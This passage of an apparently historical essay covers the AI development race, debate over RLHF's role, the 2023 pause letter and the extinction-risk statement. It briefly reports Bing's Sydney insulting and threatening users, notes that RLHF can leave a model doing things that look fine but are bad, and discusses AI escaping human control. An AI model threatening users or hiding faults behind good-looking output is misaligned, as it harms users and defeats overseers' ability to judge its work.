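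### Does every developer have to adopt the solution?

An invented example shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose researchers have found a safety method that works, each developer independently adopts it with probability 0.9, and one developer without it is enough to cause a disaster. The probability that all developers adopt it is 0.9³, or 0.73, with three developers and 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, with ten. For all ten to adopt it with probability 0.9, each would need to adopt it with probability of about 0.99. Further research would raise these probabilities only if it made the method cheaper or easier to use, whereas an enforced law could raise them directly.

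Real developers do not decide independently, because they copy one another and hire one another's staff. If they always made the same choice, the probability of all ten adopting the method would be 0.9, and the number of developers would not affect it. They might also all reject the method.

A single careless developer may not be enough to cause disaster either. MIRI's old plan assumed that the first safe superintelligence would prevent anyone from building an unsafe one. If so, only the winner of the race has to adopt the method. In the invented example, the winner adopts it with probability 0.9, or less if skipping it helps a developer win. A single winner became harder to imagine in the spring of 2023, when three companies had released broadly similar products within weeks of one another and none looked likely to leave the others far behind. People who still expected an AI to improve itself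 explosively could reply that early chatbots were weak evidence about whether that would happen.

### Can one company stop alone?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). The arms race started anyway, and one member of the AI safety community thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

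In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. It removed the promise in February 2026, as the critical commentary *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* records.

Economic models give more reason for hope than Anthropic's experience does. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

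Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Danger begins when the leading company gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, but advancing only as fast as safety research can be. At levels in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

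In this model, faster safety research makes restraint more likely. But if the danger rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, a race is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI development. Technical progress can therefore leave two companies able to stop safely, but with each still expecting the other to race. An agreement or a law could change what they expect.

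"No company can stop alone" is therefore too strong as a general rule, because a company can reasonably slow down if its rival will see it doing so and is frightened enough of the same disaster. Neither condition seemed likely to be met in early 2023. Nadella was enjoying the contest, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh find that such hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals increases the danger. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once, while the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to each other's moves.

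Companies also have to convince their rivals that they mean to be careful. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, examined this problem with two co-authors in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a paper for CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded. They studied "costly signals", statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it fails to follow through. OpenAI had published a system card, a long document about GPT-4's risks. Researchers thought well of it, but *Decoding Intentions* judged that it had done less to persuade others of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

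According to the paper, the launch created a sense of urgency inside the big technology companies, and competitors tried to speed up or get round their own safety and ethics reviews. This closely resembled the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. The paper said Anthropic had sent a better signal by holding Claude back until another company released something similarly capable, even though it lost business by waiting. OpenAI and Google gave little sign of slowing down in response.

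In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Willison quotes their letter, which 1,324 of them signed, including Amodei.

### Did alignment research help to start the race?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that Christiano and other safety researchers had done much to develop. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This gives it a lot of knowledge but does not make it helpful, and it may answer a question with more questions. Developers then usually train it on good answers that people have written. Next, people compare several of the model's answers and mark the better ones. A second model, the "reward model", learns to predict these judgements. Finally,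 reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. He thought the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI all involved people judging what an AI does, and that researchers had to get the basic version working before they could study its deeper failures. In January 2023, with the race under way, he defended this work against the criticism that it had made AI more profitable and so brought the danger sooner.

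He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done the most to speed up AI in those years, though not the top ten, and that his work had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

Habryka replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and that this had advanced AI development as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano instead thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary people, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected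 the public to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

OpenAI trained one of its earlier models on answers that people had rated highly, without reinforcement learning, and another with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. The two models may also have learned from different data, so this is only a rough test of the effect of reinforcement learning.

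Habryka found better evidence in Bing's chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. Habryka's point is still good, because a large company cares more about a chatbot's most embarrassing answers than about its average one.

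Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023, and Christiano was probably happy to accept that ChatGPT had raised a total that broad by 2–5%. They still disagreed about whether others would soon have done the same work. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and said Schulman would have done the work anyway or done something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have held off if someone had made the case against it.

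Another critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by making AI more capable if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that harm has to be weighed against benefit. He conceded that the case against safety researchers helping to train language models at all was stronger than the case against RLHF in particular.

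Competing companies eagerly adopted RLHF because it improved their products. This complicates the claim that competition drives out safety. However, Christiano acknowledged that RLHF can leave a model doing things that look fine but are actually bad, and customers have little reason to pay to fix faults they cannot see.

### The case for gradual release

OpenAI had its own safety argument for releasing AI systems step by step. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the less capable versions. Shevlane studied this in *Artefacts of Intelligence* as one of several attempts by researchers to share their work without putting society at risk.

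Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the approach in February 2023, arguing that releasing gradually stronger systems gives people and governments time to see what AI can do, adapt to it and write rules. He said the company also learns from how people use each system, so it has more than one chance to get things right. Many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon but gradually, because a long wait could end in a sudden leap, as Shah had also argued. Christiano similarly argued, in discussing RLHF, that if researchers avoid making AI useful, people will underestimate it for longer and the eventual change will be more abrupt.

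Developers can practise on weaker systems, which partly answers Yudkowsky's warning about the first critical try. This practice helps only if the weaker systems fail in the same ways as the dangerous ones.

Competition also makes gradual release difficult, because one company cannot control how fast the others move. ChatGPT was a small technical step and ran on a model already in wide use, but it set off a rush among companies many times OpenAI's size. If each release makes rivals hurry, the next systems arrive sooner and society gets less of the time that gradual release was meant to provide. Even Christiano, who thought the launch had changed timelines by only a few weeks, said it was reasonable to see it as "a really destructive decision by OpenAI".

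The launch showed the public what AI could do, but members of the AI safety community disagreed about whether this would help their cause. Habryka feared that regulation would be much harder now that both Microsoft and Google were committed to AI. Another participant in the same discussion thought that sudden breakthroughs might alarm ordinary people into supporting regulation, and that the biggest companies might welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors more than themselves.

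## What did the pause letter ask for, and why did people sign it?

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It asked the world's AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Three months earlier, Katja Grace had agreed that slowing AI down was close to a taboo subject in the AI safety community. Now the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* were covering the idea, and Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had signed the letter.

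### The demands

The letter's central request was for all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. People could keep using GPT-4 and other systems already on the market, and most AI research could continue.

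The letter asked developers and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for advanced AI, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A software company can normally sell a product until somebody shows that it does harm. The letter would have reversed that burden of proof, so that nobody should build a powerful AI system without good reason to be confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. More powerful systems would need stronger justification.

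The letter also asked developers to help policymakers set up much stronger AI governance. This would include new regulators dedicated to AI, oversight of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, and watermarks and similar methods to distinguish real from synthetic material and trace leaked models. It would also include auditing and certification, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public money for technical safety research, and institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption to come. The institute wanted a pause partly to give safety researchers and governments time to catch up.

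The letter justified its requests by pointing to the race between AI companies. It asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or replace humanity, and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions. It also cited a recent OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and said that this point had come.

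The letter cited human cloning, the genetic modification of embryos, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it, as evidence that societies can hold back a technology. Grace had used some of the same examples, and they have the same weakness here because none of them was expected to give a decisive advantage.

Six months was also very little time for so much work. The Future of Life Institute conceded in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its answers to critics, that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer". The main hope was that companies would stop racing for long enough to agree on how to proceed more safely. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, had advised on the letter. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, he also warned at the press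 conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, but thought people had to start somewhere.

### Drafting, false names and the count

The institute's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and the other signers first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting it. Many people assumed Musk was behind the letter because his foundation is a major donor to the institute.

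The institute had collected hundreds of signatures from researchers and people in the industry over the preceding weeks, and had asked them to keep the letter private until it was ready. Somebody shared it on social media early, when the public could already add names and nobody was checking them properly. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'* reported that the false signatures included those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter. The institute tightened its checks and promised that at least the names at the top of the list were genuine.

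These problems probably explain why reported signature counts differ so much. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) counted over 1,100 by the night of 28 March. Three days later Reuters reported more than 1,800, while the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) gave over 30,000. In May a study of the signers put the total above 50,000. But a copy of the letter that the institute produced on 5 May shows only 27,565, and the counter on the institute's website had reached only 31,810 by 2026. The higher figures most likely include everyone who had filled in the form, and the lower ones only the names that the institute had checked and accepted. The safest figure for 2023 is about 30,000.

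Several well-known members of the AI safety community signed, including Nate Soares of MIRI; Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and later the institute; Connor Leahy of Conjecture; and the director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Three research scientists at DeepMind also signed, although the letter asked their own employer to stop. But most of the prominent signers came from outside the AI safety community. They included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a former candidate for the US presidency, and many professors of physics, medicine, chemistry and law.

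### What early signers hoped for

In *Why They're Worried*, MIT students Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the letter's signers why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, writing to the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

Almost none of them had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signer expected one. Some strongly objected to the text itself. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

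The signatories wanted the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Many sympathised with the developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. But Perilli doubted that anyone who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let a group of researchers stop them.

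Others had reasons for signing besides persuading the companies to pause. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making AI models more reliable, would have been happy for the public to pay attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

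Most of the people interviewed did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots, and the growing power of a few companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of the low-paid workers who moderate content, and called the release of systems that nobody understands "bad engineering". One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, people should not build it.

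They all believed that AI was moving too fast and that what happened next should not be left to the market alone. They disagreed about almost everything else, including how strict the rules should be. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, while Vardi and two others raised the possibility of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

The study was coursework for an MIT class, and Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that its sample is small and skewed. It leaves out people who refused to sign, and about three quarters of those emailed did not take part. Academics are easier than executives to reach through a public address, and signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The students also asked their questions weeks after the letter came out, when it was clear that no company would pause and easy for signers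 to say they had never expected one to.

Even so, the study is good evidence that not everyone who signed feared extinction. Both the AI safety community and its usual critics could support the institute's request, for quite different reasons. This made the letter far more prominent than a statement by the community alone would have been, but it also meant that the signers had not agreed on what a pause was for.

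### Tegmark's aim, and the advice against publishing

Tegmark had not expected a pause either. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid to say so, in case others called them "Luddite scaremongers". His main aim was to make it safe for them to ask whether AI development should slow down. Political writers call this moving the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without being dismissed.

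By that standard, he thought the letter had succeeded overwhelmingly. Six months later the US Senate was holding hearings, politicians felt comfortable asking questions about AI, and people far outside the field were saying that "tech bros" should not decide the future. Tallinn said his motives were similar. He had wanted to make experts' growing fears known and see how people responded, and the strength of the response surprised him.

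Tegmark was speaking with hindsight, so his claim that the letter aimed for what it ended up achieving deserves some suspicion. But the institute's newsletter from the week of the letter gives his account some support. In it, the institute recalled the physicists who had failed to stop the atomic bombing of Japan, and invited readers to consider how likely AI companies were to pause despite commercial and geopolitical pressure.

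In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, said the institute would never have published the letter if it had listened to what "everybody" in the community was telling it. She thought these advisers plainly did not know what they were talking about, because the public was ready to hear the message.

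She did not say who had given this advice, and "everybody" is an exaggeration, since Soares, Tallinn and Leahy all signed. The rest of her account is plausible and fits the objections to a slowdown that Grace and Scott Alexander had collected. Opinion was at least more favourable once the letter was out. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), a post sharing it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, reached a score of 220 in readers' votes.

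### Yudkowsky asks for more

Soares signed the letter, but his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to. He explained why in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in the American magazine *TIME* on 29 March. He respected everyone who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He was worried about what would come after the AI described in the letter, which could compete with humans.

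He wanted developers to shut down large training runs everywhere and indefinitely, because he thought solving alignment might take decades. He also addressed enforcement, which the letter had not. He thought nuclear-armed states should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange if preventing such training runs required it. He knew this was a large request, and thought it could succeed only if policymakers understood that their own children would die if they carried on as usual. He also thought readers new to the subject deserved an honest account of what stopping would take.

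Yudkowsky had been very pessimistic about politics since 2008, and *AGI Ruin*, published nine months before the letter, did not propose working for a worldwide stop. Now he was asking for one in a magazine with millions of readers, though he had not become any more hopeful about alignment.

The article soon came up at a White House press briefing. In the comments under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the effective altruists' forum, one reader thought things were already going a little better than Yudkowsky had expected a month before. Another was appalled that such a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers. This reader saw this as naive utilitarianism, in which people justify an extreme act by the good they expect it to do.

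Whether that criticism is right depends largely on how likely one thinks extinction is. Even a serious risk of nuclear war could be the lesser evil if extinction is almost certain. But a policy that might kill hundreds of millions of people is much harder to defend if the chance of extinction is 5% or 10%, the figures Grace had reported for the typical machine-learning researcher. The letter did not specify how a moratorium would bind a developer in a country that rejected it, so it avoided this dispute.

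### Did the letter distract from present harms?

Critics on the other side thought the letter focused too much on the future. It cited 12 pieces of research on the risks of AI, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper about the harms of large language models. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, three of that paper's four authors, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, criticised the letter. Mitchell said it took many questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Ignoring the harm that AI was already doing, she said, was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

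Tegmark replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing somebody meant only that the person cited endorsed the sentence in question. The second point is not quite right, because the sentence was about AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence". Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited there, had argued that ordinary AI was already making dangers such as climate change and nuclear war worse, and she told Reuters that AI did not need to reach human level to do so. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the letter also cited, defended the letter and thought it sensible to prepare for events that look unlikely but would be devastating.

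In its answers, the institute stressed its past work on present harms, including its support for the European Union's AI Act and for limits on autonomous weapons. Much of what the letter proposed would have helped with the problems Mitchell had in mind, since auditing, liability and the labelling of synthetic material all apply to existing products. The first two dangers it raised were misinformation and the loss of jobs. But the headlines focused on the pause on future models, which would have done nothing about discrimination or fraud involving GPT-4.

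Others complained that the letter fed the hype around AI, because warning that a product might take over the world makes it sound impressive. The institute answered that AI systems were already competitive with people at many tasks, that many leading scientists thought AGI was achievable, and that several companies had made it their stated goal. It accepted that it might be wrong about how soon AGI would come. By late 2026, AI systems were proving some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so the charge that the institute had exaggerated the pace of progress looks weak.

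### What counts as more powerful than GPT-4?

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a more practical objection in April. He said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also said that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, but that the company was not and would not be "for some time".

Altman had an obvious interest in rejecting the letter, but Mitchell, who did not, also found it unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested measuring the computation used in training, which most researchers considered a good guide to a model's power. The pause could then apply to any training run above a threshold.

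This was a reasonable start, but it left a lot undecided. OpenAI had not published details of how it built GPT-4, so outsiders could only estimate where the threshold should be. The letter called for a pause that others could verify, but did not explain how. A limit on computation also would not cover a company that found a more efficient way to train. Tegmark later told Albergotti that smaller and more efficient models made everything "even more scary", and compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase.

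On 12 April the institute published a policy brief that filled in some of the detail. *FLI report* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) listed the brief's seven recommendations for an effective altruist audience, and none of them was a pause. The brief recommended that governments require independent audits, regulate access to computing power, set up national AI agencies, make developers liable for harm, prevent and track leaks of models, fund technical safety research and develop standards for labelling AI-generated content.

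If Altman's remark about GPT-5 was true, OpenAI, the leading developer, was not doing what the letter asked it to stop. It could have promised a six-month pause with little change to its plans, and its competitors might then have found it easier to do the same, but it made no such promise. The institute believed that the companies would privately welcome a joint commitment because it would relieve the pressure on each of them to keep going.

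### Would other countries catch up?

Many people feared that a pause would let other countries, above all China, overtake the United States. The institute answered that only a handful of developers could train such models and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It added that building an uncontrollable system would benefit no one.

The first part of this answer holds only for a short pause. The letter asked for "at least" six months, and the institute said the governance measures would take longer. The longer a pause had to last to achieve its purpose, the less the institute could reassure people about foreign rivals by saying it would be short.

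In September Tegmark gave Albergotti a better argument, which does not depend on the length of the pause. He called the problem of China "overhyped" and said technology lobbyists used it to block regulation. He said China had restrained its own technology companies more than America had. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in control and would be terrified of a Chinese company building a superintelligence that could overthrow it. Each government would therefore have a selfish reason to stop reckless projects at home, and they could later negotiate with each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union had done over nuclear weapons.

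Tegmark's argument depends on political leaders believing that advanced AI could escape human control. A government that expects to control the most powerful AI will want to build it first, whatever limits it puts on private companies. Persuading leaders of this danger was also the purpose he gave for the letter.

### What the public thought

Grace had guessed that people would be easy to convince, and pollsters now tested a similar idea. In early April, the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Between 58% and 61% said they would, depending on how YouGov framed the question. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to effective altruism, ran its own version that spring and found 51% in favour.

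Later polls covered broader questions. In August the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, published a survey in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), executive director Anthony Aguirre said that 80% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves and that majorities in both parties supported a federal agency to oversee them. Tegmark mentioned another poll that month in which two thirds wanted some kind of pause.

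Telling a pollster you support a pause is much easier than voting for one, or accepting slower growth or worse products in return. The phrase "some kinds of AI development" is also much vaguer than the letter's request, and the difference between YouGov's results and those of Rethink Priorities suggests that wording alone could move support by seven to ten percentage points. Still, all these polls found more support for caution than the community's pessimists had led people to expect. A major reason for not proposing a pause had been the mistaken belief that ordinary people would find the idea crazy.

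### What happened during the six months

No major developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. A year after the letter was published, Aguirre, the institute's director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and had invested vast sums in infrastructure for training even larger models.

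The signers disagreed about how much the letter had achieved. In September 2023, Bengio was encouraged by a "groundswell of alarm" and by governments' willingness to talk. Russell joked that humanity had returned to the office and finally read an email from approaching aliens. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, saw plenty of talk and "photo opportunities" but not enough action. He noted that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to revealing its models' training data.

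Governments did more over the following months. By March 2024, Aguirre could list an executive order from President Biden that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, a summit in Britain where 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety, and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. He did not think this was enough, because developers could still build and release the most powerful systems largely as they pleased.

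It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed many politicians, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The letter's influence is easier to see in the first few days. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, cited the letter when urging governments to apply the agency's AI ethics principles more quickly. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop OpenAI from releasing new GPT models. The group's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter.

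## How did the extinction-risk statement come about, and what did it achieve?

On 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies whose race had alarmed the AI safety community.

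### One claim and no demand

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble on the web page for the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is more than twice as long as the statement. In it, the organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make this easier. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took these risks seriously.

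Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. When a subject is taboo, a researcher who would happily speak up alongside others may say nothing for years and never learn that a colleague has the same worry. An anonymous survey would show this researcher that other worried people exist, but a public list of signatories also shows who they are. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quoted Hendrycks as saying that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many were expressing concern in private. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

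The organisers kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers, or about what to do, could all sign it. Hendrycks did not want to list 30 possible policies, because he thought that would dilute the message. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports that Hendrycks also expected people to object to small details in anything longer. The pause letter had this problem, as one of its own signers disagreed with almost every line.

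That letter had also suffered from false signatures, including one in the name of China's president. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The checks took time, and some supporters complained that new names were slow to appear, but no similar false signature got onto the list.

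The pause letter made a specific request, so anyone could see six months later that no company had complied. It also got people talking about slowing AI down, which the extinction-risk statement did not mention. But the letter's organisers had to defend the length of the pause, the choice of GPT-4 as the threshold and their answer on China, and the leading companies rejected the request. Hendrycks's organisation avoided these arguments and persuaded the companies' leaders to sign its statement, though nobody could check whether signers had kept to it.

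Worley (2023), in *Statement on AI Risk*, was pleased that Eliezer Yudkowsky had also signed. Yudkowsky had rejected the pause letter because he thought its demands were too weak and it understated the danger. The new statement contained no demands, but it explicitly mentioned the risk of extinction.

### What were people agreeing to?

The statement was short and did not specify how AI might cause extinction, though the organisers' website divided the risks of AI into eight categories, including chemical weapons, disinformation and loss of control. The statement also gave no date or probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it.

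Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement but explained two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI threatened humanity with extinction. He had thought the statement put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons and asked for a similar effort on each, which he considered "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and decided to stop signing group statements.

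Schneier may have been unusual, as "extinction" is hard to miss in a sentence of 22 words, but his case shows that the list is poor evidence of what any particular signer believed. It is also poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed, because the organisers chose whom to approach and people who disagreed had nothing to sign. Their press release described the coalition as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, but a list of names can't establish that. A survey better measures how common the worry was, and the one Katja Grace had cited suggests that the signers were not a tiny fringe.

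Effective altruists discussed the statement's comparisons with pandemics and nuclear war under the forum post *Statement on AI Extinction*. One reader asked why the statement left out climate change, which they saw as the one major risk the world was handling well. This reader thought governments neglect pandemics and nuclear war, so giving AI the same priority was not very reassuring. Others replied that a comparison with climate change would provoke both sides of American politics, and that many people would refuse to put AI on the same level.

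### Krueger's account of the taboo

David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge, had the idea of using a single sentence. On the day of publication, O'Brien of the Associated Press wrote that Krueger had helped push for the statement and that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction. Hendrycks's organisation ran the project and first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI. From there the text reached several of the leading companies, where some employees signed it.

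On 2 February 2026, Krueger testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee that was studying how to regulate AI (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). He said he had learned about deep learning, the method behind modern AI, from Hinton's online lectures in 2012, and had realised that it might produce superintelligence within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping to hear good reasons not to worry about extinction, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it". He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. He believes this delayed the public debate by years.

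He has given several explanations for the silence. In *Diary of a Doomer*, his memoir of twelve years of arguing about the subject, he recalls colleagues who thought that real AI was too far off to matter. He considered this a bad argument even if they were right about the date, because preventing a disaster might take major research breakthroughs, close international cooperation or both. He told O'Brien that scientists also did not want to appear to claim that AI was conscious or "doing something magic". He thinks an AI system can be dangerous without consciousness or goals of its own. As late as April 2023, Krueger (2023) was still asking why so many researchers played the danger down, in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment article for *New Scientist*.

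Krueger told the committee that 2023 was a "watershed moment" and that "unfortunately" ChatGPT had come out in the same year. OpenAI actually launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six months before the statement, so the launch had plenty of time to influence the people who signed. O'Brien's report linked the growing worry directly to ChatGPT and similar chatbots.

Krueger did not credit ChatGPT with the turning point. In his testimony, he mentioned it only as a setback, because the AI companies then became extremely powerful and harder to regulate. He remembered researchers becoming steadily more concerned over more than a decade, partly because AI kept improving faster than almost anyone expected. He had been concerned himself for about ten years before ChatGPT's release. In 2023, people like him became able to voice this long-held concern in public and find colleagues willing to join them.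 ChatGPT's launch may well have helped to break the taboo.

### Who signed and who stayed away

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the time the *New York Times* reported on it. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed, although their company had rejected the pause. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed, as did several professors at Chinese universities. Hendrycks's organisation counted signatories from more than two dozen countries, including Russia, India and Pakistan.

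The organisers also found signatories outside computer science, including experts on pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. A former president of Estonia signed, as did the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who had warned about global warming in a 1989 book. McKibben told O'Brien that the world had ignored the early warnings about the climate, and that it seemed smart to think AI through before it was "a done deal".

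Yann LeCun did not sign, and neither did any other leader at Meta. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, so two of the three winners were now publicly warning about a danger that the third dismissed. Meta's absence was a serious gap by the community's own reasoning, because a single large developer that rejects the danger can keep a race going. Elon Musk's name was also missing at first, and effective altruists wondered whether the organisers had avoided asking him because he was so controversial.

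### Did the statement change what governments did?

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, almost immediately shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that reports of an existential risk would worry people and that he wanted to reassure them, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In Washington, a reporter asked John Kirby of the National Security Council on 31 May whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby answered that the administration had taken the promise and challenges of AI seriously "since coming into office", according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023).

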